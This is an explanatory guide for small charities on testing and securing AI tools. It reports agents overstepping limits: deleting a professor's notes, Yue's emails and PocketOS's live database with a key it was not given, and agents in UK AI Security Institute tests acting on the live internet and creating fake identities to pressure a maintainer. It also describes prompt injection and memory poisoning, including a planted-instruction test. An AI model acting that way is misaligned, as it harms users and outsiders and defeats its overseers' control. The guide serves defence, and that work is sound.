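Some businesses try to influence AI assistants' answers through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, a practice Microsoft described in February 2026 and called AI recommendation poisoning. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations on other topics. Attackers have used the same memory feature to steal data in demonstrations.

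In 60 days Microsoft found more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were ordinary businesses, and free tools for making the buttons were available online. Unlike training-data poisoning, this is already happening outside the laboratory. But Microsoft counted attempts, and its report doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone got worse advice as a result. Microsoft also said that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked in Copilot.

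Suppose the invented charity's director clicks such a button on the website of a firm that sells case-management software. Two months later she asks her AI assistant to compare five products, and that firm's comes first. Every statement in the comparison might be true. To find out why the firm came first, she would have to open the assistant's memory settings, which few people ever check.

### How well people catch errors

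People often miss errors when they review AI output, although the usual advice is to "keep a human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the output before anyone uses it. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 American doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulated inbox, with errors in four of the drafts. Most of the doctors missed each error, and together they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

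Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists were scoring images, so the figures don't carry over to text, but a volunteer reviewing a summary on a subject she barely knows is closer to the least experienced group.

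One cause is that people overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Another is that checking takes effort. Reeves (2026) writes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

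A false summary can also change what a reviewer remembers. In the road accident study, 83.6% of people who read an accurate summary answered correctly about the video, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. A caseworker who reads the AI summary of an interview first may remember the client saying something she never said.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes experiments in which people researched political issues with a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups' knowledge improved by almost the same amount. This is a good reason not to forbid staff to use chatbots for background reading. It is a much weaker reason to rely on them for a deadline or a witness statement, where one wrong date can harm a client even if chatbot users are better informed on average.

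### Checks that find particular errors

A request to review an AI summary should ask the reviewer to trace each claim to the passage that supports it, because someone who reads only the summary can judge only whether it sounds right. The caseworker can ask the assistant for the page and exact words behind each claim, then search for those words in the original document. She needs to check the original because assistants alter quotations too. In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of answers containing direct quotes had significant problems with them. She should also read the sentences before and after the quoted passage, where qualifiers like "except" and "until 2024" tend to appear.

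Checking a summary with 13 claims takes 26 minutes at two minutes per claim. Reading the 40-page report at two minutes a page would take 80 minutes, so the summary still saves nearly an hour. A six-page refusal letter takes only 12 minutes to read, and summarising it would lose the caseworker time and add risk, so short documents that decide something are best read in full.

Tracing the summary's claims back to the report can't reveal what the summary left out. To find omissions, the caseworker should list what she is looking for before she reads the summary, such as the client's clan, the client's home district and the treatment of people who return, then search the report for each, including alternative spellings. If something important depends on what the summary left out, somebody has to read the relevant chapter.

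Checking an AI search answer against its cited page can't reveal a planted falsehood, because the false page does contain the claim. Staff need to ask who runs the site, when the page appeared, and whether an organisation with its own people in the area reports the same thing. Ten sites carrying the same text count as one source. Asking a second chatbot is weak confirmation, because it may retrieve the same pages.

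The charity should keep the audio until someone has checked the transcript against it, and should listen again to every passage that mentions a name, date, number or act of violence, and to any pause where the tool wrote words.

Translating a text back into the original language catches some reversals of meaning but can miss other errors. Persian, for example, uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". If a client says that her mother-in-law threatened her, then refers to the mother-in-law only by that pronoun, the tool may write "he" in English. Translating "he" back into Persian restores the original pronoun, so the error doesn't show, but the English statement now seems to describe a threat from a man. A human interpreter can read the English version aloud to the client in Persian before she signs it, which gives her a chance to say that the person who threatened her was a woman.

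## What changes when the tool can act or depends on add-ons?

An AI agent can act on a misreading before anyone at the charity has seen it, for example by changing a record or sending a letter, whereas a wrong summary does no harm until someone relies on it. AI tools also depend on extensions, connectors and other software from outside suppliers, and a fault in any of these can expose the charity's data even if the model makes no mistake.

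### Three causes of excessive agency

Excessive agency lets a model's wrong or manipulated output turn into a damaging action. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks to third in 2026.

The invented refugee legal-aid charity has an agent that reads the shared inbox, updates contact details in case records and sends replies. The agent has too many functions if its mail connector can also delete messages, which the job never requires. It has too many permissions if the director set it up with her own account, because it can change everything in every case file though it only needs to update phone numbers and addresses. It has too much autonomy if it can send a client's details to a new address without anyone approving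 the message.

OWASP illustrates the remedies with an example in which an attacker uses a prompt injection in an incoming email to make a summarising assistant forward the user's messages. A connector that can't send mail would prevent this, and so would a login that only allows reading. Requiring the user to press "send" would give her a chance to stop it. An agent whose job is to send replies can't use the first two remedies, so a charity using one would have to rely on a person approving each message. A limit on the number of messages sent per hour could reduce the damage, though it wouldn't prevent the first wrong message.

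OWASP also advises developers to have the system that receives a request check whether the action is allowed, instead of leaving that decision to the model. An instruction in the system prompt such as "never delete a case record" only makes deletion less likely. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete records, the database will reject the request whatever the model writes.

### One misreading at three levels of access

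A client emails the charity to say that she has left her husband. She gives his new email address so that staff will recognise it, and asks them never to reply to him. The agent misreads the message and takes the address to be hers. The model makes this same mistake in every row of the table, without any attack.

| Access | What the agent does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Tells the caseworker that the client has a new email address | The caseworker may notice the mistake when she opens the message; the record is still correct |
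| Draft-only | Prepares a change to the record and a reply confirming Thursday's appointment, addressed to the husband | Both wait for the caseworker, who can reject them if she compares them with the client's email |
| Full access | Changes the record and sends the reply | The husband learns when and where to find his wife, and later messages go to him too |

With read-only access, the caseworker could still copy the wrong address into the record, but that takes another human mistake. With draft-only access, the outcome depends on how carefully she checks the draft, which looks convincing because the client's name and appointment are right. With full access, she can correct the record later, but she can't take back the email.

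Permission names can hide these differences. Google's standard permission for creating drafts in Gmail also covers sending them, so a product that its supplier describes as draft-only may have permission to send emails. Whether it does so depends on the supplier's software. The charity should read the consent screen when it connects the tool rather than rely on the product's description.

### Deletions that nobody asked for

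In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked a Claude agent to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that the agent had found only one wrong page number and hadn't corrected it. Baude restored everything from Dropbox, a storage service that keeps earlier versions of files, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also reports.

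Baude had apparently given no instruction about deletion, and few people would think to. Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, according to Fortune (2026), did give one. In February she was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. She told it to look through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. It isn't clear whether she got the emails back.

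The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was too large. When an agent's context grows too long, the software replaces the older text with a summary, and she said her instruction to wait had been lost this way. A test on a small inbox therefore can't show how an agent will behave on a much larger one.

The best-documented case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds, but the volume turned out to hold the live database.

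According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked. The agent hadn't been given a key for this task, but it found one that PocketOS had stored in an unrelated file for managing web addresses. The hosting company, Railway, accepted the deletion request without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too. The next morning, customers arrived at car rental counters and staff had no record of their bookings.

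Railway later recovered the data, according to both Crane and the hosting company (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane wrote the post before the recovery, so many people who shared it may still think the data was lost for good.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower keys did exist, but that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. He describes keys limited to one workspace or one project, which would have reduced the damage an agent could do elsewhere. But these keys weren't limited to one kind of action, such as changing a web address, so Crane's complaint seems at least partly justified. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

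Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The text shows that the rules were in the agent's context, but it is poor evidence of why the agent broke them, because the model produced the explanation afterwards as a likely answer to an angry question.

The evidence for another, larger loss is much weaker. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a programmer who told an agent to work only on copies, but lost about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. Some of the folders in the copy were pointers to the originals, and the agent followed them. The only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The mechanism is plausible, though, and shortcuts in a shared drive pose the same risk.

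These cases became public because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often agents delete things by mistake. Baude and PocketOS could recover their data because copies survived the agent's deletion, while the programmer reportedly had no copy elsewhere. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, responded to the PocketOS case by recommending very limited permissions and backups in more than one place. For the invented charity, a backup folder on the shared drive wouldn't count as another place if the agent can open the drive.

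### A browser agent acts as the person who is logged in

A browser agent can click buttons and fill in forms on any site the user can open. It is convenient and powerful because it doesn't need a separate connector for each service.

When a caseworker logs in to the case database, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her for the rest of the session. The browser sends the cookie with every request, so if an agent clicks a button in the same browser, the database treats the click as hers. The same applies to her email, the charity's bank and the government portal where she files appeals, if she is logged in to them. An agent she asked only to book a meeting room could therefore also withdraw an appeal.

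Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a page in one tab can't read the user's email in another. A browser agent can read both and carry text between them. In August 2025 the browser company Brave showed how this can be exploited in Comet, a rival browser made by Perplexity, using a Reddit comment that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, it looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, found a login code in their open Gmail account, and posted both as a reply to the comment.

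Providers acknowledge this in their own warnings. When Anthropic launched its browser extension in August 2025, it advised users to start with trusted sites and avoid those involving financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information, which would rule out most of a legal-aid charity's work. Writing about its Atlas browser in December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be completely solved. It recommended working logged out where possible, checking each confirmation request carefully, and giving the agent a specific task instead of telling it to deal with the inbox as it sees fit.

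Newer models resist hidden instructions much better than those of 2025, but agents that use them have just as much authority to act for the user. If an agent misreads a form, even with no attacker involved, it still submits the form in the caseworker's name. The simplest way to limit that authority is to give the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the site the task requires.

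### What happened in 10 of 122 test runs

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It had run a hacking challenge in a simulated network 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, the agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

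In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

The test conditions were very different from those in an office. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules, but similar behaviour also occurred when the instructions were correct. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely this behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents treated the situation as fictional. It sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

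The 8% figure therefore doesn't mean that a charity's inbox agent has an 8% chance of deceiving a stranger. An agent told to sort mail has little reason to attack a software project, and commercial products keep their filters on. But those filters look for hacking, so they might not stop an agent from emailing a landlord for a missing document when nobody had told it to contact him.

In both the AISI runs and the PocketOS deletion, the agent used access that people had provided for another purpose to help with its task. AISI had granted internet access for downloading tools, and PocketOS had stored a key for managing web addresses. This matters in an office too. When the invented charity decides what its agent may do, it should consider everything the agent can reach, including a file of passwords on the shared drive, not just the task it has in mind.

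### Extensions that copy chats

A browser extension is a program that adds a function to a browser, such as blocking advertisements. Many extensions can read every page the user opens, including conversations with a chatbot.

In December 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than 6 million users on Chrome, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants and sending them to its maker. Related extensions from the same publisher brought the total to more than 8 million users. The copying continued even when the VPN was switched off. An automatic update had added this feature in July, so people who checked the extension when they installed it before then would have found nothing. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, which is meant to indicate good quality.

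A volunteer might well install a free VPN to protect clients. To check for this kind of risk, the charity can open the browser's list of extensions and look in each one's details for permission to read and change data on all websites. Many legitimate extensions have this permission, including most ad blockers, so it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. But if nobody can explain why an extension needs it, the charity should remove the extension.

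### Add-ons for agents

An agent's add-ons are riskier than most browser extensions because they can use whatever the agent can use. People publish add-ons called "skills" for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email. Each skill is a package of instructions and code for a particular task, such as managing a calendar. In February 2026 Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public library and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. Most of these came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords.

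Anyone can recognise the sign of this trick, which is an instruction to download a separate program from an unfamiliar site or to paste a command into the window where programmers type commands. A user who sees this in an add-on's instructions should stop and ask someone. Some genuine tools require these steps, but a volunteer who wants help with a calendar doesn't need those tools.

Other malicious add-ons give the user no such warning. In September 2025 Koi Security found one that let AI agents send email through Postmark, a mail service. Fifteen versions had worked normally, but the next secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an outsider. People were downloading the add-on about 1,500 times a week. It carried Postmark's name, but Postmark hadn't made it. Organisations can check for this kind of impersonation by seeing whether the service's own website links to the add-on, instead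 of searching for the add-on by name. Checking once isn't enough to catch a bad update, which is a good reason to keep very few add-ons.

### One supplier's keys to many organisations

Connectors usually keep working after the person who set them up has logged out, because the supplier stores an access key, often called a token, which the connected service accepts in place of a password. An attacker who steals the token can use it without needing the password or the code sent to the user's phone.

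In August 2025, attackers stole such tokens from the systems of Drift, an AI chat tool for business websites run by the software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases, and the attackers used the tokens to export data from them. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. Several were security companies, whose own defences did little good because the requests came with a valid token from a tool they had approved.

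The attackers then searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other services, which could let one theft lead to others. If a member of staff at the invented charity had once typed the shared drive's password into a support note, attackers who breached the chat tool could have used that password to read witness statements on the drive.

The Beacon breach also began with a stolen key, though that key gave access to the supplier's own storage. In both cases, an attacker didn't need to target a particular charity or even know that it existed. Small organisations tend to buy the same few affordable products, so one supplier's mistake can expose hundreds of them on the same day, and each can do very little about it then.

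A charity can keep fewer connections open. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce accounts have a page listing the outside apps that can access them. Someone should check it for apps that nobody uses and for permissions that are broader than the job requires, such as full access to mail for a tool that only reads a calendar. Deleting an app from a phone or cancelling its subscription doesn't remove its permissions, so the charity has to revoke them on that page.

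### Small apps with open databases

AI coding tools let people without programming experience build an app by describing it. A volunteer coordinator could make an intake form for new clients in an afternoon, with a login page and a list of cases. The app may seem to work properly and still let anyone on the internet read the list of cases.

In many of these apps, the page in the visitor's browser requests records directly from a database. The database needs a rule that sets which records each visitor may see. If the coding tool never wrote that rule, or wrote it badly, the login page hides the records on the screen, but the database will still send them to anyone who makes the right request. That isn't difficult for someone with a little technical knowledge, because the browser has to receive the database's address to display the page.

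In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for the coding-tool company Replit, scanned 1,645 apps that people had made with a competing product, Lovable. He found that 170 of them, about one in ten, exposed information such as names, email addresses and financial details. His employer had an interest in the result, but the flaw was real and is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The share may have changed since then, because Lovable and similar companies have added security checks, but a check that only confirms that an access rule exists doesn't show whether the rule lets the right people in.

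The coordinator can check for the most basic failures by creating two test accounts with invented clients. If one account can see the other's client, or if a client's page opens in a private browser window without a login, the app isn't safe to use. She can also check the database's control panel. Supabase, the service behind many Lovable apps, has marked tables without access rules as "Unrestricted".

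An app can pass all of these tests and still have an open database, because the tests only cover what the pages show. That may be acceptable for a rota without surnames or phone numbers. For a form that collects refugees' reasons for fleeing, the charity needs someone to query the database directly, as an intruder would, before the first client fills it in.

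## How can an organisation check a workflow before relying on it?

The coordinator's two test accounts are a small version of a check that an organisation can run on any AI tool. Two members of staff can do a fuller version in a day if somebody has already asked colleagues which tools they use. They should check one workflow (one job from start to finish) at a time, because the same assistant may be safe for sorting mail but unsafe for answering it.

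Suppose the invented refugee legal-aid charity is considering an AI tool that would read every message in its shared email inbox, label it by subject and urgency, draft a reply, update contact details in the case records and send an acknowledgement. The day might include half an hour on the list of tools, two hours on the workflow and the provider, an hour and a half writing test messages, two hours running them and half an hour deciding.

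### What published checklists leave out

Most checklists an organisation will find concentrate on its data. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sends suppliers its nine-page *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which covers training data, privacy, bias and environmental impact. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name and has no questions about connectors or the actions a tool can take, although the ACLU's separate security review may cover these. ThinkTech's 47-question *AI Procurement Checklist* has similar gaps, but it recommends asking whether buyers can test the product on their own data.

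The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business* explains prompt injection, but a business could complete its nine-item checklist without testing the tool or finding out what it can open. The ASU Lodestar Center's *Responsible AI*, written for nonprofits, recommends policies, training and control of shadow AI, but leaves out prompt injection, supplier questions and testing before use. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man covers permissions, untrusted content and supplier questions, but gives no test procedure.

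CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework*, for humanitarian organisations, goes much further, with an impact assessment, formal decision points and technical checks that continue after launch. It suits an agency running a large project better than a charity that has only one day for checks.

### A list of tools that people will admit to using

The charity can't rely on its subscriptions to find out which AI tools people use. The Philanthropist's *Canadian non-profits are using AI* (2026) cites a global survey of close to 350 nonprofits in which 92% were using AI, but 80% were using it individually and ad hoc. Threatening staff would probably make the charity's list of tools less accurate without stopping people from using them. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* cites a survey of 6,000 knowledge workers in which 46% said they would keep using unapproved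 tools even if their employer banned them.

A survey template from the training company Nexacu recommends that a leader send the questions, that answers be truly anonymous, and that the survey stay open for a week. Anonymity is difficult with twelve staff, because perhaps only one of them handles housing cases in Farsi. The charity could collect unsigned paper slips that ask about tasks and tools, with no question about role or language:

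- Which AI tools have you used for our work, including on your own phone?
- Was the account yours or the charity's?
- What kinds of information did you put in?
- Did you connect the tool to a mailbox, calendar or drive?

The slips should also include a question about AI features in ordinary software such as Zoom or Grammarly, which people may not think of as AI tools.

The director can promise not to discipline anyone for what they disclose, but she shouldn't promise that nothing will happen. If a volunteer has uploaded a client's medical report to a personal account, the charity may have to tell the client or the regulator. She should explain this before people answer.

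The list will also help with grant applications. Charity Digital reports that BBC Children in Need may ask applicants about their use of AI, and that other funders take differing positions on AI but all want applicants to be honest about using it.

According to the slips, two volunteers at the invented charity already paste intake emails into personal chatbots to find out what the emails are about. If the charity rejected the new tool, it would still have an unapproved version of the same workflow.

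### One row for each step

The two staff members then write down what each step of the workflow involves. For email intake, the completed table looks like this.

| Step | What data enters | Who can write text the tool reads | What it can change or send | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the message | The message and its attachments | Anyone who knows the address | A label that decides how soon staff read it | A detained client whose message waits in the wrong pile |
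| Draft a reply | The message, earlier emails and the case file | Anyone who knows the address, and anyone whose letters are in the file | A draft that staff may send | A client whose details appear in a reply to somebody else, and her relatives abroad |
| Update contact details | The message and the client's record | Anyone who knows the address | The address and phone number in the record | A client whose violent husband then receives her letters |
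| Send an acknowledgement | The message | Anyone who knows the address | An email to an outsider that no one has read | A client who relies on a wrong deadline |

To fill in the fourth column, they should look at the permissions the tool has, whatever the supplier says the tool will do with them. David C of the NCSC says that, at worst, a prompt injection is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to everything the tool can use. The charity can therefore ask what a stranger could do with the tool's login. For the drafting step, the stranger could read case files and write to people outside the charity. The step also exposes the tool to untrusted content, so it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

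### Questions for the provider

Large providers publish many of the answers in their terms, so the staff can look those up and email the supplier about the rest.

| Question | A usable answer | An answer that needs a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| How long do you keep our messages and the tool's answers? | A number of days, including for backups and safety logs | "As long as necessary" |
| Does anyone train on them? | A contract term forbidding it without the charity's written consent | "You can opt out" |
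| Which subcontractors receive them? | A current list with countries, and notice of changes | "Trusted partners" |
| Can we see who used the tool, what it opened and what it did? | A log the charity can read and export | "We monitor all activity" |
| Who has checked your security? | A recent independent report covering this product | A badge on the website |
| When would you tell us about an incident? | A deadline in hours or days, and a named contact | "Promptly" |

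The term on training with customer data needs to cover every company involved, because the firm that sells the tool often rents the model from another. The *GAI Terms of Use Checklist* from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in the state, has a good example. It says neither the model provider nor the provider of any application built on the model may use customer data to develop or improve its services without explicit written consent. The ACLU suggests also asking when the supplier's employees can read users' prompts and the tool's answers.

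A supplier's security report might be a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether the supplier's controls worked over a period of time. The report is worth having, but it usually won't show whether the model follows instructions hidden in an email.

The charity should therefore also ask the supplier what happens when an incoming email contains instructions for the tool. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, since no filter catches every wording. A supplier that makes this claim either misunderstands the problem or is relying on the buyer to misunderstand it. The supplier should acknowledge that some attacks will succeed, give their measured success rate and the test conditions, and explain what the software prevents the tool from doing after a successful attack.

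ThinkTech advises rejecting a tool if the supplier gives any unacceptable answer about data, the model or legal compliance. That is too strict for a small charity, because one question is whether the supplier can explain individual predictions, and few suppliers of language models can. The charity should apply the rule only to questions that matter for the data in its table. Vague retention terms rule out a tool that handles witness statements, but may be acceptable for one that drafts public leaflets.

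### Testing with invented records

The staff set up a test mailbox and several invented clients, because real emails can identify people even without their names.

An organisation should test the product with the settings and connectors it plans to use, even if the underlying model has excellent published scores. For this reason, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a British government framework, separates evaluating a model from testing the whole system around it. Published tests may also differ greatly from real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two well-known sets of safety test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

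The staff can make the test mail resemble the charity's real mail by taking every tenth message from recent months and writing an invented one of the same type, length and language. Two people can write 60 messages in an hour and a half, at three minutes each. A chatbot could write them faster, but its messages would probably be too tidy and too similar.

Before running any tests, the staff write down the right result for each message and decide what counts as a failure. Labelling an urgent message as routine is a serious failure, while labelling a benefits message as "housing" is a minor one. They then run five kinds of test.

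1. **Ordinary tasks.** They run each of the 60 messages once.
2. **Awkward cases.** They write ten more messages that a tired person might also get wrong. One might be a cheerful thank-you note that mentions detention in its last line. Others could be a photographed letter dated 03/04, a forwarded thread about two clients, or a request from a man for his wife's appointment time.
3. **Languages.** A fluent speaker writes and marks some messages in each language the charity serves, including misspelt ones.
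4. **A planted instruction.** They hide a harmless request in a test letter, asking any AI tool that reads it to add the name of a particular fruit to its output. They try this in the email, in an attachment, in white text and in a signature, without telling the tool to expect it. If the draft reply includes the fruit as requested, the tool has followed a stranger's instruction. If it only reports that the letter contains an odd request, it has passed.
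5. **A lower-privilege account.** They restrict one invented client's record to a single caseworker, then log in as a volunteer and ask the tool about that client by name and by description. A tool set up with the director's login may reveal the record even though the volunteer can't open it herself. Searching the files already in use for wrong permissions is a separate job.

They should run each awkward case several times, because the tool's answers vary. If it mislabels the thank-you note one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have an 11% chance (0.8^10). Each run needs a fresh conversation with the memory feature off, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

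*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind, with 90 prompts and 9,000 answers per model. It found that models with similar scores on ordinary tests can differ about tenfold in their expected number of failures in use.

### What sixty clean results prove

Suppose the tool handles all 60 ordinary messages without a failure. This result limits how high its true failure rate is likely to be, though the rate is probably not zero.

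If the tool fails on a share p of messages, the chance that n independent messages all succeed is (1 − p)^n. With p at 5% and n at 60, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a tool that fails this often would rarely get a clean result. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this is roughly 3/n. Doctors have long used this "rule of three" for operations with no observed complications.

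| Clean trials | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Sixty trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just below 5%. If the invented charity receives 200 emails a week, that rate would mean almost ten failures a week.

If the test included only a few messages of a particular kind, the bound for that kind is much weaker. If six of the 60 messages were urgent and the tool labelled all six correctly, it could still be mislabelling up to 39% of urgent messages. Twelve Tigrinya messages with no errors give an upper bound of 22% for that language. To get the bound for urgent messages down to 5%, the staff would need to write roughly 60 urgent messages.

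Repeated runs of the same message don't count as new trials either. Three runs of 20 messages produce 60 results, but if the tool treats each message the same way every time, only 20 are informative. Kaur's rough correction is to divide the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per message and ρ measures how alike the runs are, from 0 to 1. With three runs and a ρ of 0.5, the 60 results count as about 30 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 10%.

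One failure in 60 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to nearly 8%. If the staff then change a setting, they should test it on new messages, because a clean result on the same ones proves little once the tool has been adjusted to fit them. They should also set the number of trials in advance, since the simple formula doesn't hold if they keep testing until the figures look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for deciding when to stop as results come in, but it requires more statistical knowledge than most charities have.

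Whether a test finds failures also depends on how carefully people look for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how carefully researchers looked for harm whenever a study reports none. Someone who checks only the labels won't notice that a draft reply left out the client's hearing date.

### Why the bound doesn't cover an attacker

The calculation assumes that future messages come from the same source as the test messages. Even a harmless-looking change can break that assumption. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a statistical guarantee failed on new items that differed only slightly from the items used to set it. If a government office introduces a new letter, the charity's 60 messages may no longer represent its mail.

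An attacker deliberately makes his inputs unlike the ones tested, by sending only wording he already knows will work. If one wording in a million would hijack the tool, a test of sixty ordinary emails would almost certainly miss it. Kaur shows that a clean result on inputs from one source puts no limit on how often the tool may fail on inputs from another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

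If the fruit appears in a reply, the staff know that the planted instructions can hijack the tool, but if all eight fail, they know only that those eight didn't work that day. It would be wrong to use 3/n to estimate a real attacker's chances, because a real attacker would adapt, and Kaur counts a hundred attempts that build on one another as a single trial. The charity therefore has to judge the risk of attack from the workflow table, by asking what the stranger could do if an attempt succeeded.

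### Use, use with limits, or do not use

The worst case in the table comes first in the decision, and the test results second.

- **Do not use** the tool for a step if a mistake or a hijacking could cause harm that nobody could undo, staff wouldn't see it in time, and the charity can't remove the access that makes it possible. The same applies if personal data would go to a provider without usable answers on training and retention, or if the volunteer's account revealed the restricted record and nobody can fix this.
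- **Use with limits** if removing some access, or having a person check the output, would reduce the worst case to something the charity could put right.
- **Use** if the worst case is already that mild, even with a stranger in control, and the tests found no serious failures.

If a step has a bad worst case, good test results don't make it safe to rely on, because the tests don't cover attackers. Testing can also rule out a step that looked safe on paper. The invented charity might reach these decisions.

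| Step | Invented test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Label the message | No serious failure in 60 messages, but the thank-you note mentioning detention came out as routine in 3 of 10 runs | Use with limits: someone reads the routine pile the same day |
| Draft a reply | The fruit appeared when the instruction was in an attachment | Use with limits: no access to case files or older mail, and a caseworker edits and sends the draft |
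| Update contact details | No failures | Do not use: any stranger can ask for a change, so a caseworker confirms it with the client first |
| Send an acknowledgement | One reply included an invented deadline | Do not use: an ordinary automatic reply with fixed text does the job |

The charity gets less than the supplier offered, but it keeps most of the time saved on sorting. It should also tell the two volunteers that the approved tool replaces their personal chatbots, or they may keep using both.

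### When to test again

Staff should save the messages, the correct answers and the completed tables so that a retest takes less than a day. When something changes, they can repeat only the parts of the test that it affects.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, or someone edits the system prompt | All five kinds of test |
| A new connector, permission or set of documents | The workflow table, the planted instruction and the lower-privilege account |
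| A new language, client group or type of letter | New ordinary and awkward messages of that kind |
| New provider terms or a new subcontractor | The provider questions |
| A serious error or near miss | The case that went wrong, in several versions, and the decision |

A supplier may change the model without telling anyone. CDAC Network's procurement guides are meant to secure notice of such changes, among other terms, but a charity with a standard subscription may not get it. The charity could instead run ten of the saved messages every month and compare the new answers with the earlier ones. If an update made the tool fail on 30% of messages, the check would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, the chance would be only 40%, so the monthly check can't replace a full retest after an update the charity knows about.

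## Which precautions work, what do they cost, and what should follow an incident?

The most reliable precautions still work when the model does what an attacker wants. If the invented refugee legal-aid charity's email assistant can't open the case files, a hidden instruction can't make it leak them. Filters and staff training make failures less likely but give no protection when they fail. An organisation with little time should therefore start at the top of this table and work down.

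| Precaution | What it limits | Cost at the invented charity (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data out of the tool | Leaks to the provider, theft, display to the wrong colleague | A caseworker adds names and facts herself, about 5 minutes a letter |
| Remove a connector or a way to send data out | Theft through prompt injection, stolen access keys | Staff copy text across by hand or search the web themselves |
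| Least privilege | Theft, oversharing, mistaken changes and deletions | An afternoon to set up and an hour a month to maintain |
| Approval before sending, paying or deleting | Wrong or hijacked actions | 20 drafts a day at 2 minutes each, or 40 minutes |
| Filters, training and policy | Some of every risk | Half a day a year for each of twelve staff, plus false alarms |

### Limits that don't depend on the model

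Keeping data out of a tool protects it from the provider's staff, courts, thieves and curious colleagues. In the Beacon breach, the attacker couldn't get Victim Support's case records because the charity hadn't stored them in Beacon. However, this precaution doesn't prevent false answers, and it is hard to apply to translation because the caseworker needs the details.

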